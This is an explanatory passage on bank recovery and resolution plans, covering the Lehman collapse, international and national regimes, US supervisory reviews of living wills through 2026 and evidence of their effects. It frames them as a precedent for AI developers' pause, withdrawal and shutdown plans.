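# Bank recovery and resolution plans as a precedent for AI developers' pause, withdrawal and shutdown plans

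## How banks plan for their own failure

In a recovery plan, a large bank sets out how it would restore its finances under severe stress, while it is still viable. A resolution plan, or living will, describes how to wind down or restructure the bank if it is failing, without wider damage or a public rescue. Governments began requiring these plans after the 2007–08 financial crisis, and banks and their supervisors now have more than a decade of experience with them. Some people propose that AI developers keep similar supervised plans for pausing a model's training, withdrawing a model from use, or closing the company down.

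### Lehman Brothers and the rescues of 2008

The demand for plans goes back to September 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers, a firm of about $600 billion, filed for bankruptcy on the 15th. The insurer American International Group, a company of about $1 trillion, collapsed and was bailed out immediately afterward, according to the FDIC (the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US agency that insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks). The FDIC illustrates the size of the emergency response with the Federal Reserve's balance sheet, which doubled to about $2 trillion in the six weeks after Lehman's filing.

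Officials improvised most of their response to the 2008 financial crisis. The US government had no explicit policy of rescuing firms that were "too big to fail", as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2015), but it rescued several for that reason during the crisis. It let Lehman Brothers fail. The group had 209 registered subsidiaries. Its failure involved insolvency proceedings in more than eighty legal jurisdictions and over $1 trillion of creditor claims in the United States alone, as Fleming and Sarkar reported in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014).

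Much of the difficulty lay in Lehman's over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that two parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. Fleming and Sarkar, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describe a long settlement that proceeded differently for different groups of creditors. Their most relevant finding for living wills is that poor planning before the filing "may have substantially reduced the value" of what remained for creditors, and that a more orderly process could have avoided some of the investors' losses. The "may" is warranted because nobody can observe how a well-planned Lehman bankruptcy would have gone.

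Regulators lacked both legal power and preparation in 2008. The FDIC could take over an insured bank, but it had no authority over a bank's parent company or over an investment bank like Lehman. Krimminger (2009), then an FDIC official, called the ad hoc response inevitable because "no playbook existed" for taking over an entire complex financial organisation. A statute can give officials the power, but they also need to know before a crisis which of 209 subsidiaries runs the payment systems, or which contracts will end on the morning of the bankruptcy filing.

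The FDIC (2011) examined how it might have handled Lehman with the powers Congress later gave it, and concluded that creditors would have recovered substantially more, at no cost to taxpayers. The FDIC was assessing its own new powers in hindsight, so its conclusion is better read as an argument for those powers than as evidence that they work.

Governments also wanted plans because investors who expect a rescue lend to a large bank too cheaply, and the bank then takes too much risk. A believable plan for failure, in which shareholders and bondholders clearly lose money, should weaken that expectation in advance, so the plan is useful even if the bank never fails.

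### Recovery and resolution

*Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014) is the international template for both plans. It sets out twelve standards that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies, adopted in October 2011. The 2014 edition added guidance without changing the standards. The standards are not law, so each country has to write its own legislation to meet them.

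Under the template, the bank writes and maintains the recovery plan. The plan must contain credible options for restoring financial strength, both when the trouble is specific to the bank and when it affects the whole market. It must cover shortages of capital (the owners' funds that absorb losses) and liquidity (cash to meet payments as they fall due). Typical options include issuing new shares or selling a business line. The bank's management decides whether to use them, prompted by recovery indicators. These are measures with preset thresholds, and a breach obliges management to consider acting on the plan.

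The FSB assigns the resolution plan not to the bank but to the resolution authority, the public body with legal power to take over and resolve a failing bank. The bank's senior management supplies information. The plan applies once the bank is no longer viable, or is likely to become unviable, and has no reasonable prospect of recovering. The FSB also wants authorities to step in before losses have wiped out all of the shareholders' funds.

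Resolution also differs from recovery in its aim, which is to save the company's critical functions rather than the company itself. These are the services whose sudden end would harm outsiders and which others could not quickly replace. A resolution can succeed even if the owners lose everything and the directors lose their jobs. Ruth Smith, who runs resolution at the Bank of England, writes in *Planning to fail* (2026) that resolution frameworks "are not designed to prevent a firm from failure".

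In practice, recovery and resolution overlap. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes a bank approaching failure that takes recovery measures while preparing its own bankruptcy filing. Meanwhile, the FDIC prepares to take the company over in case neither works. Both start preparing for resolution before recovery fails, because once it has failed there may be only days left.

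### Who writes the plan under each law

The United States departs from the FSB's division of labour by requiring the largest banking groups to write their own resolution plans, under section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that reformed US financial regulation. The same requirement applies to any other financial company that a council of regulators has placed under Federal Reserve supervision. Each plan must show how the company could go through ordinary bankruptcy rapidly and without serious harm to US financial stability. The eight US banks on the FSB's list of global systemically important banks file every two years, alternating full plans with narrower ones, and other large banks file every three. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans together. If a company does not fix the obstacles to an orderly failure, the two agencies can impose stricter requirements, limit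 its growth or activities, or make it sell businesses. In May 2026 the agencies published their review of the 2025 plans from the eight largest banks and reported no shortcomings or deficiencies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026).

Title II of the same law is the backup. It lets the government handle a failing financial company outside bankruptcy law when bankruptcy would endanger financial stability. Two federal agencies or offices must recommend this, and the Treasury Secretary must then decide in consultation with the President. The FDIC becomes receiver, taking the place of the shareholders and managers and running the company. A large US bank is therefore covered by two resolution plans. The bank writes one for bankruptcy, and the FDIC writes one for Title II that draws heavily on the preparations in the bank's plan.

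In the US, the FDIC also requires a plan for the insured bank inside a group, separate from the parent company's section 165(d) plan. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut more than half of the required content of these insured-bank plans and to raise the size at which a bank must file from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. The higher threshold would exempt 16 of the 48 banks now covered, according to an FDIC staff count reported in ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026).

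The European Union follows the template more closely. Its Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 requires the bank to write the recovery plan and the resolution authority to write the resolution plan. *How bank recovery and resolution frameworks can provide a blueprint* (Smoleńska, Després and Rozumek, 2024) describes the rules for recovery plans. The bank's board must take responsibility for the plan, test it against several scenarios and update it at least once a year. Supervisors judge whether the plan is reasonably likely to maintain or restore the bank's viability quickly and effectively once a crisis trigger has been met. They can order the bank to fix material weaknesses in the plan and, as a last resort, to reduce its risks or change its strategy or governance. If the bank's finances deteriorate, they can require it to carry out measures it chose for the plan.

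In the United Kingdom, the Banking Act 2009 created a permanent regime for failing banks. The Bank of England, as resolution authority, sets each bank's strategy, mainly according to its size. Smith explains that, under the policy in force since January 2026, a bank with more than £40 billion in assets should expect a strategy based on bail-in, which means writing down a failing bank's debt or turning it into shares so that investors bear the losses. For banks with between £25 billion and £40 billion, the Bank of England chooses case by case between bail-in and transferring the business to a buyer or to a temporary bank under public control. For smaller banks, it may decide that a modified insolvency that pays depositors first is enough. Since 2019, the largest British banks have also had to assess how ready they are for the authority's strategy and report on this publicly.

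A plan's strengths and weaknesses depend on who writes it. A bank knows its own systems and contracts better than any official does, but it has an incentive to portray itself as easy to wind down because it faces penalties if it is found not to be. An authority that writes the plan has a strong incentive to be realistic because it would have to carry out the plan if the bank failed, but it depends on the bank for nearly all of its facts. The US system relies on supervisors to notice when a bank's plan makes winding it down look easier than it would be.

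### What a US plan contains

The contents of a section 165(d) plan are easiest to understand as responses to what went wrong in 2008. The obstacles the FDIC lists include competing insolvency proceedings in several countries, foreign authorities holding on to local assets, interrupted services, trading partners closing out their contracts, and too little money or information.

Each plan centres on a strategy for handling the bank's failure. By 2019 the eight largest US banks had all chosen single point of entry, in which only the parent company fails and absorbs the losses while its operating subsidiaries stay open. The banks also include alternatives, such as lists of businesses they could sell and ways to wind down particular subsidiaries, because market conditions at the time might not suit the preferred strategy.

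The strategy needs money that will still be available after the bank has failed. A Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2017 requires the eight banks to maintain a minimum amount of loss-absorbing capacity, including plain long-term bonds that the parent company issues and whose holders know they may lose money. To keep the parent simple, the rule also bars it from borrowing short-term from outsiders and limits the kinds of derivatives it may enter into with them, among other restrictions. In its plan, each bank estimates how much capital and liquidity each important subsidiary would need during a failure, and decides where to keep it. Money placed in a subsidiary beforehand is sure to be there and reassures the local regulator, but it is hard to move if the loss occurs somewhere else. Money kept at the parent can be sent where it is needed, but it is less certain to reach a particular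 subsidiary and less reassuring to that subsidiary's regulator.

Governance triggers are meant to ensure that the board considers bankruptcy early enough. An orderly bankruptcy is expensive, so the board has to file while the company can still pay for it, which is earlier than most boards would like. Banks therefore tie their running estimates of capital and liquidity to internal triggers. When a bank reaches one, it follows a prepared procedure to bring the decision to senior managers and directors, and it notifies the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. Later triggers lead to the release of money to subsidiaries and finally to a decision on whether to file.

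Banks also plan for what regulators call operational continuity, which means keeping the staff, systems and contracts behind critical functions working through a failure. A bank records which suppliers support which operations. It rewrites contracts so that suppliers cannot end them merely because the parent has failed, sets aside working capital in the subsidiaries that provide shared services, and plans how to retain essential staff. It also plans for payment and clearing systems to require more collateral for continued access.

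Derivatives get separate treatment because of Lehman's collapse. These contracts often let the other side terminate when a bank, or its parent, enters insolvency. If thousands of counterparties do so at once and sell the collateral, prices fall and other firms suffer losses. Title II stays terminations for one business day so that the FDIC can move the contracts to a new owner. But that stay does not apply in bankruptcy, and it was unclear whether foreign courts would respect it. In 2017 US regulators fixed much of this problem by requiring the largest banks to write similar stays into their contracts.

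The last element is legal structure. Banks used to create subsidiaries for tax or compliance reasons, with little thought for how anyone would take the group apart. The plans now include criteria for judging whether a new or existing entity would make that harder, and the FDIC says the process has led to fewer legal entities and simpler ownership. Part of each plan is public, and the rest, which includes the commercially sensitive detail, goes only to the regulators.

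### Single point of entry in numbers

An invented example shows how a loss passes through a banking group. Suppose a parent company owns one bank, which has $500 billion in assets. The bank owes $435 billion to depositors and other outsiders and $25 billion to its parent, which leaves $40 billion of equity. The parent has $80 billion in assets, made up of its $40 billion stake in the bank, the $25 billion loan and $15 billion in cash. It owes $50 billion on long-term bonds, which leaves $30 billion for its shareholders.

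Now the bank loses $50 billion on bad loans. Its assets fall to $450 billion against debts of $460 billion, so it is insolvent. The parent cancels the $25 billion loan and gives the bank its $15 billion of cash.

| Subsidiary bank, $ billion | Before | After the loss | After the parent's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 500 | 450 | 465 |
| Owed to depositors and other outsiders | 435 | 435 | 435 |
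| Owed to the parent | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Equity | 40 | −10 | 30 |

The bank is solvent again, with $30 billion of equity. It opens the next morning, and no depositor has lost anything. The loss has moved up to the parent. The parent's only remaining asset is the bank, worth $30 billion, and it still owes its bondholders $50 billion, so it fails. Its shareholders lose their whole $30 billion. The bondholders exchange their $50 billion of bonds for the shares of the recapitalised group, which are worth $30 billion, so they lose $20 billion, or 40 cents on the dollar. Shareholders and bondholders together bear the original $50 billion loss, without any cost to the public.

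The legal steps differ by route. Under Title II, the FDIC would leave the parent's old shares and bonds behind in the receivership and move the bank into a new "bridge" company. It would later exchange the creditors' claims for securities in the successor. The FDIC expects the whole process to take at least nine months. In a British bail-in, the Bank of England would use its statutory powers to convert the debt into equity. Under a US bank's own bankruptcy plan, the parent would send its resources down to the subsidiaries before filing, so the plan depends heavily on its triggers.

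The strategy works in this example because the loss was small enough. If the bank needs at least $25 billion of equity before anyone will trade with it, this parent can cover a loss of at most $55 billion. Wilmarth argues in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* that imposing losses on the parent's shareholders and bondholders will not provide the resources a failed megabank needs. Whether he is right depends on how large the loss is and how honestly the bank has measured it, so the arithmetic cannot settle the question.

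A bank can be solvent on paper and still lack the cash to pay depositors who want their money back, and converting its bonds into shares does not raise any. Title II provides a government credit line for this purpose. The FDIC cannot use it to absorb losses and must repay it from the proceeds of the resolution or, if those fall short, from charges on other financial companies. A company in ordinary bankruptcy has no such credit line, which is one reason the section 165(d) plans cover liquidity at such length. The FDIC acknowledged in April 2024 that no global systemically important bank had yet gone through resolution.

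### The terms on the AI side

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The proposals for AI plans concern three actions. Pausing training means halting work on a model while the company keeps operating. Withdrawing a model means ending or restricting access to one that people already use. Winding down a company means closing it in an orderly way and deciding what happens to its weights, customers and staff.

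## US supervisors' findings on living wills, 2014 to 2026

Supervised plans are useful only if supervisors can tell a workable plan from one that merely reads well. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have tried to make this distinction with section 165(d) plans since 2012. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks, and in May 2026 they found no new faults at any of the eight. They based both judgments on documents, models and exercises, without having seen any of these banks fail. A supervisor of AI developers' plans would start with the same kind of evidence.

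### The test in the Dodd-Frank Act

Under the Act, the two agencies can fault a plan if they determine either that it is "not credible" or that it would not facilitate an orderly resolution of the company in bankruptcy. In a June 2024 letter to Citigroup, the agencies explained that an orderly resolution must take a reasonable time and substantially reduce the risk to financial stability, though it need not remove all of that risk (Federal Reserve, 2024). The Act does not define "credible", and the agencies have given the word its meaning through guidance and the letters they send to banks after each review.

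A bank cannot face the Dodd-Frank Act's penalties unless the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly find that its plan is not credible. This protects the bank from one agency's unusual view, but it also lets the more lenient agency decide the outcome.

A deficiency is a weakness that both agencies consider serious enough for the plan to fail the test. The agencies tell the bank what is wrong, and the bank must submit a revised plan by a deadline. If the revised plan does not fix the problem, the agencies can jointly impose stricter requirements on capital, borrowing or liquidity, or restrict the bank's growth, activities or operations. If the bank still has no adequate plan two years after they impose these measures, they can jointly order it to sell assets or businesses.

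A shortcoming is less severe than a deficiency, and the category comes from the agencies' rule, not the Act. The bank should fix it by the next plan. If it does not, the agencies may jointly find that plan not credible, but they do not have to. A shortcoming does not start the two-year period that leads to forced sales, so a bank can leave one unresolved for a long time. Citigroup has had one open since 2022.

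### The rounds from 2012 to 2022

Banks have often waited close to a year to learn the result of a review, and once much longer.

| Plans due | Feedback | Wait | Result for the largest US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | August 2014 | 10 months | Feedback that the agencies had to clarify in February 2015 |
| July 2015 | April 2016 | 9 months | Five of eight plans failed the statutory test |
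| July 2021 | November 2022 | almost 17 months | Earlier shortcomings closed; a new one at Citigroup |
| July 2023 | June 2024 | almost 12 months | Derivatives shortcomings at four banks |
| July 2025 | May 2026 | almost 11 months | No new shortcomings or deficiencies |

Jonathan Gould wrote resolution plans for banks when the requirement was new. He now heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and sits on the FDIC's board. *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (Gould, 2026) gives a hostile account of the early rounds. The agencies at first wanted a new plan every year. In April 2013, a few months before the second plans were due, they asked for more information and moved the deadline to October. They told the banks to skip the 2014 plan. In April 2016, they rejected five of the plans submitted the previous July, and according to Gould they based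 the rejections on expectations they had never made public.

Gould's complaint is about fair notice and does not show that the five rejected plans would have worked. Nobody, including the agencies, had much experience with such plans then, and supervisors reading a first set of plans will probably find problems they had not thought to ask about. But the burden of that learning fell on the banks, which had spent months preparing plans without knowing the standard.

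Alongside the rejections, the agencies issued guidance for the 2017 plans and instructed the banks to "satisfactorily address" it. The banks generally followed it so that their plans would pass. The agencies did not ask for public comment on largely the same guidance until 2018, and they adopted the final version in 2019. Guidance is generally not supposed to bind anyone under US administrative law, but a bank that ignored this guidance risked a joint finding against it and, eventually, a forced break-up.

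The later findings dealt less with the plan as a document and more with whether a bank could carry it out. The weaknesses that the agencies found in the 2019 plans included some banks' limited ability to produce, under stressed conditions, the data needed to carry out their strategies. Markets Media reported that in November 2022 the agencies decided these banks had fixed the problem and said they would expand their testing in the next review. The agencies also found a new shortcoming in the integrity and management of Citigroup's data, and required the bank to submit a plan by the end of January 2023 for fixing it.

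Wrong or late data can make a sound strategy fail, because a board that has the wrong figures for its subsidiaries' cash and debts, or waits a week for them, may file for bankruptcy too late. Michael Hsu, then acting Comptroller, said of the Citigroup decision that resolvability is "about capabilities, not just passing a paper test", according to Banking Exchange's *Regulators Tell Citigroup to Address Data Management Issues*.

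### The derivatives test of 2023

The agencies tested the banks' capabilities more directly when they reviewed the 2023 plans. They found shortcomings related to derivatives at Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. All four have large trading businesses, and their plans must show how they would close out or transfer thousands of contracts after the parent company files for bankruptcy.

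While unwinding these contracts, a bank may have to pay another firm to take one over, post more collateral to keep another open, or absorb losses when a hedge disappears before the position it protected. The bank models these costs and includes them in the estimates of capital and liquidity needs used to set its bankruptcy triggers. Regulators call these estimates resolution capital execution need and resolution liquidity execution need.

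Suppose a parent has $60 billion that it can send to its subsidiaries and estimates from its models that they will need $45 billion. Its board therefore plans to file for bankruptcy before the parent's resources fall below $45 billion. If unwinding the derivatives would really raise the need to $55 billion, a parent that files with $45 billion left will be $10 billion short. One or more subsidiaries may then fail along with the parent, which single point of entry is supposed to prevent.

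The agencies asked Citigroup to simulate its unwind under a scenario different from the one in its plan, to test whether it could quickly produce accurate figures for conditions it had not prepared for. Citigroup had to do this once in a short time, which the agencies called the fast run, and again after checking the results through its normal governance, which they called the slow run.

The agencies concluded that Citigroup could not incorporate updated stress scenarios and assumptions into its forecasts. They also found that unreliable data, and weak controls meant to compensate for it, had contributed to materially inaccurate estimates of capital and liquidity needs. The bank also could not model the unwinding of its contracts counterparty by counterparty. This matters because some counterparties would agree to transfer their contracts to another dealer, while others would terminate as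 soon as they could.

The Federal Reserve considered these weaknesses a shortcoming, but the FDIC considered them a deficiency because of their size and effect, and determined that the plan was not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution. Because the Federal Reserve did not join that determination, Citigroup's plan did not fail the statutory test, and the Act's sequence of penalties never began. Both agencies had seen the same test results but disagreed about how bad a result has to be before a plan stops being credible, and neither the Act nor the letter sets a threshold.

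Citigroup had until September 2024 to send the agencies a list of remedial steps with a timetable. It had to show in its 2025 plan that it had completed them, with evidence from its own testing and independent confirmation that its controls worked and its derivatives figures were reliable.

Parts of the review went better for Citigroup. In a separate test, the bank coped when the agencies changed the conditions under which it managed its collateral. It also showed that it could adapt its daily cash forecasts to the heavier reporting demands of a resolution. It failed when it had to combine data from many places and recalculate under new assumptions.

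The agencies found a more mundane weakness at Goldman Sachs, which had let a UCC-1 filing lapse. This filing is a public notice that a creditor has a claim on particular collateral, and without it other parties in a bankruptcy may be able to challenge the claim. In a later letter to the bank, the agencies wrote that the lapse could have undermined the execution of its strategy (Federal Reserve, 2026). Goldman Sachs told them that it had since made the necessary filings and added their upkeep to its resolution planning programme.

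For the 2025 plans, the agencies asked Citigroup about its assumptions that it would have enough money when it filed for bankruptcy and that foreign authorities would cooperate, neither of which a bank can verify alone. Citigroup had to explain how it would keep its critical operations going if its resources were well below the estimated need, for instance by selling parts of the business or slowing down payments. For each important foreign jurisdiction, it also had to identify the approvals or other official actions its strategy required, how it would obtain them, and what might prevent it from doing so.

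### The letters of 2026

The clean result the agencies announced on 22 May 2026 also covered 56 foreign banks, the ABA Banking Journal reported. In their letters to the US banks, the agencies concluded that all four banks with derivatives shortcomings had fixed them.

But the clean result covers only new findings. In the May letter to Citigroup, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published, the agencies kept open the data shortcoming from the plan the bank had submitted nearly five years earlier, in 2021. They said it overlaps with problems behind a consent order, a formal enforcement order that the Federal Reserve issued against the bank in October 2020. They expect to close the shortcoming only once Citigroup has dealt with those problems.

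The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026) announced the agencies' feedback on another group of plans on 29 September 2026. Five of these organisations are American and ten are foreign, and they had submitted their plans by October 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) includes a template letter for banks below the largest size category that had plans due that month, and another for 53 of the foreign banks that filed in July. The agencies wrote individually to each of the eight largest US banks, so those letters contain more information about what the reviewers examined.

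### Did the plans improve?

There is some good evidence that they did. Citigroup told the agencies that it had built a new forecasting system, centralised its data sources and gained the ability to model several scenarios with adjustable assumptions. These are close to the abilities it lacked in 2023. Goldman Sachs divided its derivatives into finer groups so that it could make different assumptions about how easily it could transfer each group. Bank of America improved its wind-down tool to estimate needs from positions on dates outside its normal production cycle, according to Banking Dive.

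In a new exercise, the agencies also asked Citigroup and Goldman Sachs to adapt to a situation in which their subsidiaries needed more money than the parent holding company had available. Both banks found ways to raise funds and pass them down, and the agencies judged their forecasting robust and flexible. The options included selling assets faster, delaying payments that were not critical, and borrowing from backup sources such as the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral. These options would be limited in a real crisis, because assets sell for less when other banks are also selling, and a subsidiary can borrow only against collateral it still has. But unlike a written strategy, the exercise showed that the banks could calculate a shortfall and take a response to senior management.

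The 2025 plans were "targeted" plans, narrower than the full plans of 2023, so the agencies had less to find fault with. That explains only part of the result, because the 2021 plans were also targeted and the agencies still found a new shortcoming at Citigroup.

A change in supervision probably explains some of the rest. A law firm writing on Mondaq called the result a marked departure from past practice, because in every earlier cycle at least some of the eight banks had received a shortcoming. The firm pointed to the second Trump administration's deregulatory policy and to staff constraints at the agencies. It also noted that the agencies gave far less detailed instructions for the 2027 plans than for the 2025 plans, and relied more on banks' internal checks.

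When the agencies closed the derivatives shortcomings, they relied on each bank's plan and on reports from its risk management and internal audit departments. These departments are independent of the traders and the planning team, but they work for the bank. In 2024 the agencies had asked Citigroup to demonstrate that it could view derivatives by counterparty. In 2026 they recorded that the bank had addressed the point by "representing" that it could. The Citigroup letter does not describe a second fast run, although repeating the exercise under another unfamiliar scenario would have been the most direct way to find out whether the bank's figures had become reliable.

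The new leadership was only partly responsible for this, because the agencies had already invited the banks in the 2024 letter to rely on internal testing and independent confirmation. This reliance also makes sensible use of limited staff if internal auditors report bad news candidly, but it leaves the agencies with less evidence of their own. The banks almost certainly improved their derivatives models, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

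In 2026, supervisors found the banks better able to forecast and respond under the conditions they tested. Even a bank that performed well in every exercise might still fail in a way its plan did not cover. In an exercise, staff are still in their jobs, computer systems work and depositors are not withdrawing their money. The agencies also praised Citigroup and Goldman Sachs for "considerable effort" in working out which foreign approvals they would need. That research may help a bank ask the right authority at the right time, but it does not commit the authority to agree.

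### Gould's objection

Gould abstained when the FDIC's board voted on the May 2026 letters. In a statement from the OCC (2026), he called the letters "relatively benign" but the product of a "seriously flawed" process that he considers extralegal. His legal objection is to the requirements that the agencies have added through guidance and letters without first consulting the public. He does not dispute that the law requires section 165(d) plans, and in his January speech he accepted that it makes sense for a bank's managers to write them, because managers have a role in an ordinary bankruptcy.

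Gould's main example is the capital and liquidity estimates described above. The Act does not mention them, yet they can limit what a bank does with its money today and may determine when it files for bankruptcy. Gould checked some of these models for banks before he took office, and says they depend heavily on assumptions and lack the rigour of other financial models. The poor results of the 2023 test are consistent with his view, though the agencies drew the opposite conclusion and told the banks to improve the models.

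He also doubts that the plans are useful. He described them as the output of a compliance exercise, with long narratives and endless appendices that a director or an official would struggle to use in an emergency. He pointed out that neither Credit Suisse nor Silicon Valley Bank followed its plan when it failed in 2023. In his May statement he added that the failure of a very large bank will "almost certainly" not go according to plan. He also complained that supervisors keep adding requirements, first for plans, then for capabilities, and then for assurance that the capabilities work.

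Gould's two objections need different remedies. If the agencies imposed requirements without proper consultation, they could propose the same requirements as a formal rule. That would not help if the estimates and plans are of little use. Gould wants the agencies to address both objections by turning binding guidance into rules or rescinding it, reconsidering the triggers built on the estimates, and asking for new plans only every five to ten years.

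Gould is probably right that events will depart from the plan, but banks may still have reason to prepare. The agencies have responded by changing the scenario and testing whether the bank can adapt, as they did in 2023 and again with the shortfall exercise. Gould regards this as more planning. The disagreement is over whether practice with one set of unexpected conditions helps with another. It probably helps with general abilities, such as finding out quickly how much cash each subsidiary has, and helps less with a detailed sequence of steps.

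### Hill's alternative

FDIC Chairman Travis Hill has also criticised long plans, but his concrete proposals so far concern the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks. In a speech to the US Chamber of Commerce on 9 June 2026, he said he was sceptical of requiring "lengthy narrative plans" and wanted to focus on information the FDIC would use in a failure, according to American Banker's *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*. Large banks tend to fail with less warning than small ones, which leaves officials very little time to understand a bank's systems well enough to sell the bank.

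He proposed letting a large bank pay less for deposit insurance if it showed that it could quickly fill a virtual data room, a secure online collection of the documents that buyers would need. A bank could also qualify by giving the FDIC temporary access to its own or its suppliers' systems, so that the agency could build the necessary connections in advance. According to Compliance Alliance, the formal proposal later in June would also end the FDIC's judgements on whether insured banks' submissions are credible. Gould voted for the proposal and said in the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement at FDIC Board Meeting* (2026) that the FDIC should spend its resources on rebuilding its ability to carry out resolutions.

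Hill has gone less far on section 165(d). In a May statement on the FDIC's own bulletin, he said he expected to discuss with the Federal Reserve how to reconsider elements of the process. The two agencies would have to agree on any change to their joint rule, and the Act would still require banks to submit plans and the agencies to judge them. Fast access to data helps the FDIC find a buyer for a failed bank, whereas a section 165(d) plan depends on the bank's own managers filing for bankruptcy in time and with enough money left.

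Citigroup's test supports part of Hill's argument and shows a gap in it. The bank's weakness was in its data and models, and a long narrative could easily have hidden it. But giving officials faster access to unreliable figures would not have made them more accurate. The agencies discovered how inaccurate the figures were by making the bank use them.

### The case for keeping the reviews

The 2023 findings are the strongest evidence in favour of the reviews. Half of the largest US banks, four in all, had weaknesses in a part of their strategy that was central to Lehman's collapse, and one of the four had materially wrong estimates of its needs. The agencies told the banks in June 2024 and considered the problems fixed less than two years later. Goldman Sachs's lapsed filing was easy to correct in advance but could have been a serious problem during a bankruptcy.

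These discoveries are also relevant to Gould's proposal for longer intervals between plans. If the banks had filed only every ten years after 2019, the agencies would not have received another plan until 2029. Banks change a lot in ten years as they buy businesses, replace systems and enter new markets. The agencies could still run tests between plans, but the Act's penalties depend on a finding about a plan, so a bank that did badly in a test would face only ordinary supervisory measures.

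Those ordinary tools may sometimes be enough. Citigroup's older data shortcoming has the same causes as the problems behind its 2020 consent order, and the agencies are waiting for the bank to comply with that order. The resolution review seems to have identified a problem that supervisors were already pursuing by other means. The derivatives test is a better reason to keep the reviews, because it showed that a bank could not redo its calculations when the scenario changed.

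Banks could therefore update descriptions of their strategy and structure less often, as Gould suggests, while the agencies continued to set unfamiliar scenarios every two years and checked the results themselves. This would remove much of the paperwork that he and Hill object to, but testing would require more supervisory staff at a time when the agencies have fewer to spare.

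## Whether resolution planning changed large banks

The US agencies' letters show that banks fixed particular weaknesses, but not how much living wills changed large banks overall. That is hard to establish because most bank regulation changed in the same years. Governments raised capital requirements, introduced liquidity rules and stress tests, limited mergers and, in Britain, made large banks separate retail banking from investment banking (ring-fencing). Large banks faced most of these rules together and small banks faced few of them, so a simple comparison of the two groups measures the combined effect of living wills and the other rules.

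Planning could have changed a bank's legal structure, the money it holds in case it fails, or its ability to act under pressure. Researchers have also looked at whether investors stopped expecting rescues and began charging large banks more, which would be an indirect sign of success.

### Legal structure

If resolution plans made banks simpler, large groups should have fewer subsidiaries. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), a consultation draft, found that the average global systemically important bank still had 1,203 subsidiaries in 44 jurisdictions. The number rose until 2011 and seemed to fall from 2011 to 2014. The data after 2014 are unreliable. In 2017 the commercial database used for the count expanded its coverage of US banks' subsidiaries, which produced an apparent jump, while Federal Reserve data showed the number for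 US banks falling.

The fall in the United States is probably real, and it fits the FDIC's claim that planning led to fewer legal entities. But banks had other reasons to close subsidiaries. Higher capital requirements made some businesses less profitable, and a bank that leaves a business no longer needs the subsidiaries that ran it. Other rules directly changed how banks were organised. The Federal Reserve requires the largest foreign banks to put their US subsidiaries under an intermediate holding company. Britain's ring-fencing rules forced a similar reorganisation.

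The count is also a poor measure of how hard a bank would be to resolve. Only 5% of the subsidiaries were banks, although these tend to hold most of a group's assets. Non-financial companies made up 57%, and funds, trusts and similar vehicles made up 22%. A group could close a hundred dormant companies without making its failure any easier to manage. It could also set up a service company to employ the staff and own the systems that several subsidiaries share. This would add one to the count but help in a resolution, because the shared staff and systems would keep working if one of those subsidiaries failed. Even a useful reorganisation does not determine what happens in a crisis. Credit Suisse had reorganised its legal entities before it failed in 2023, and the Swiss authorities still chose to sell it.

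### Money for a failure

Large banks have much more capital to absorb losses than they had in 2008. The Financial Stability Board found that the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets (assets weighted by how risky they are) rose from about 12% in 2011 to about 16% in 2018 at systemically important banks. Capital rose more at these banks than at other banks, but the difference was often not statistically significant. As a share of total unweighted assets, the global banks still had less capital than the others, at about 6% compared with more than 7%.

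The clearest change is in long-term debt that can absorb losses. By 2020 most global systemically important banks met their final requirement for it. In Britain, where the equivalent requirement dates from 2016, all eight major banks met it by 2022 and together held more than £500 billion of loss-absorbing resources, according to Rees and Ahmad (2022).

Separate rules required banks to issue this debt, and would have had the same effect on a bank that had never written a plan. The plans may have had more influence on where a group keeps its money, since a US bank has to estimate what each important subsidiary would need. But another rule could also explain where the money is kept. Under international standards, foreign authorities should require a global bank's large local operations to hold 75% to 90% of the loss-absorbing capacity they would need on their own.

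The evidence on cash is even weaker. Cash and central bank reserves grew faster as a share of assets at systemically important banks than at other banks, but the new liquidity rules could explain that. The figures also cover whole banking groups, so they do not show whether the cash is in the subsidiary that would need it.

### Funding costs

If living wills weakened the expectation of a rescue, they should have raised large banks' funding costs. *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018), a New York Fed staff report, tested this using data on 159 US banks from 2009 to 2016, 23 of which had to write living wills.

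They used synthetic control, building a stand-in for each affected bank from a weighted average of unaffected banks. They chose the weights so that the stand-in closely matched the real bank before the rule began. Any gap that opened between the two afterwards is the estimated effect, and running the same test on the unaffected banks shows how often a gap of that size appears by chance.

Cetorelli and Traina examined the effect on each bank's annual cost of capital, which is the average of what it pays for equity, deposits and other debt, weighted by how much of each it uses. They took the cost of deposits and other debt from interest payments. Nobody can observe the cost of equity directly, so they estimated it as the rate of return that would reconcile a bank's share price with analysts' forecasts of its earnings.

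One study found that living wills raised banks' cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, or about 10% of total funding costs. The increase was larger at banks that had posed more systemic risk in 2011. The cost of deposits did not change detectably, which supports the finding because deposit insurance already protects most depositors. Multiplying each bank's increase by its assets gave a total of about $42 billion a year, which the study interprets as a reduction in the subsidy from expected bailouts.

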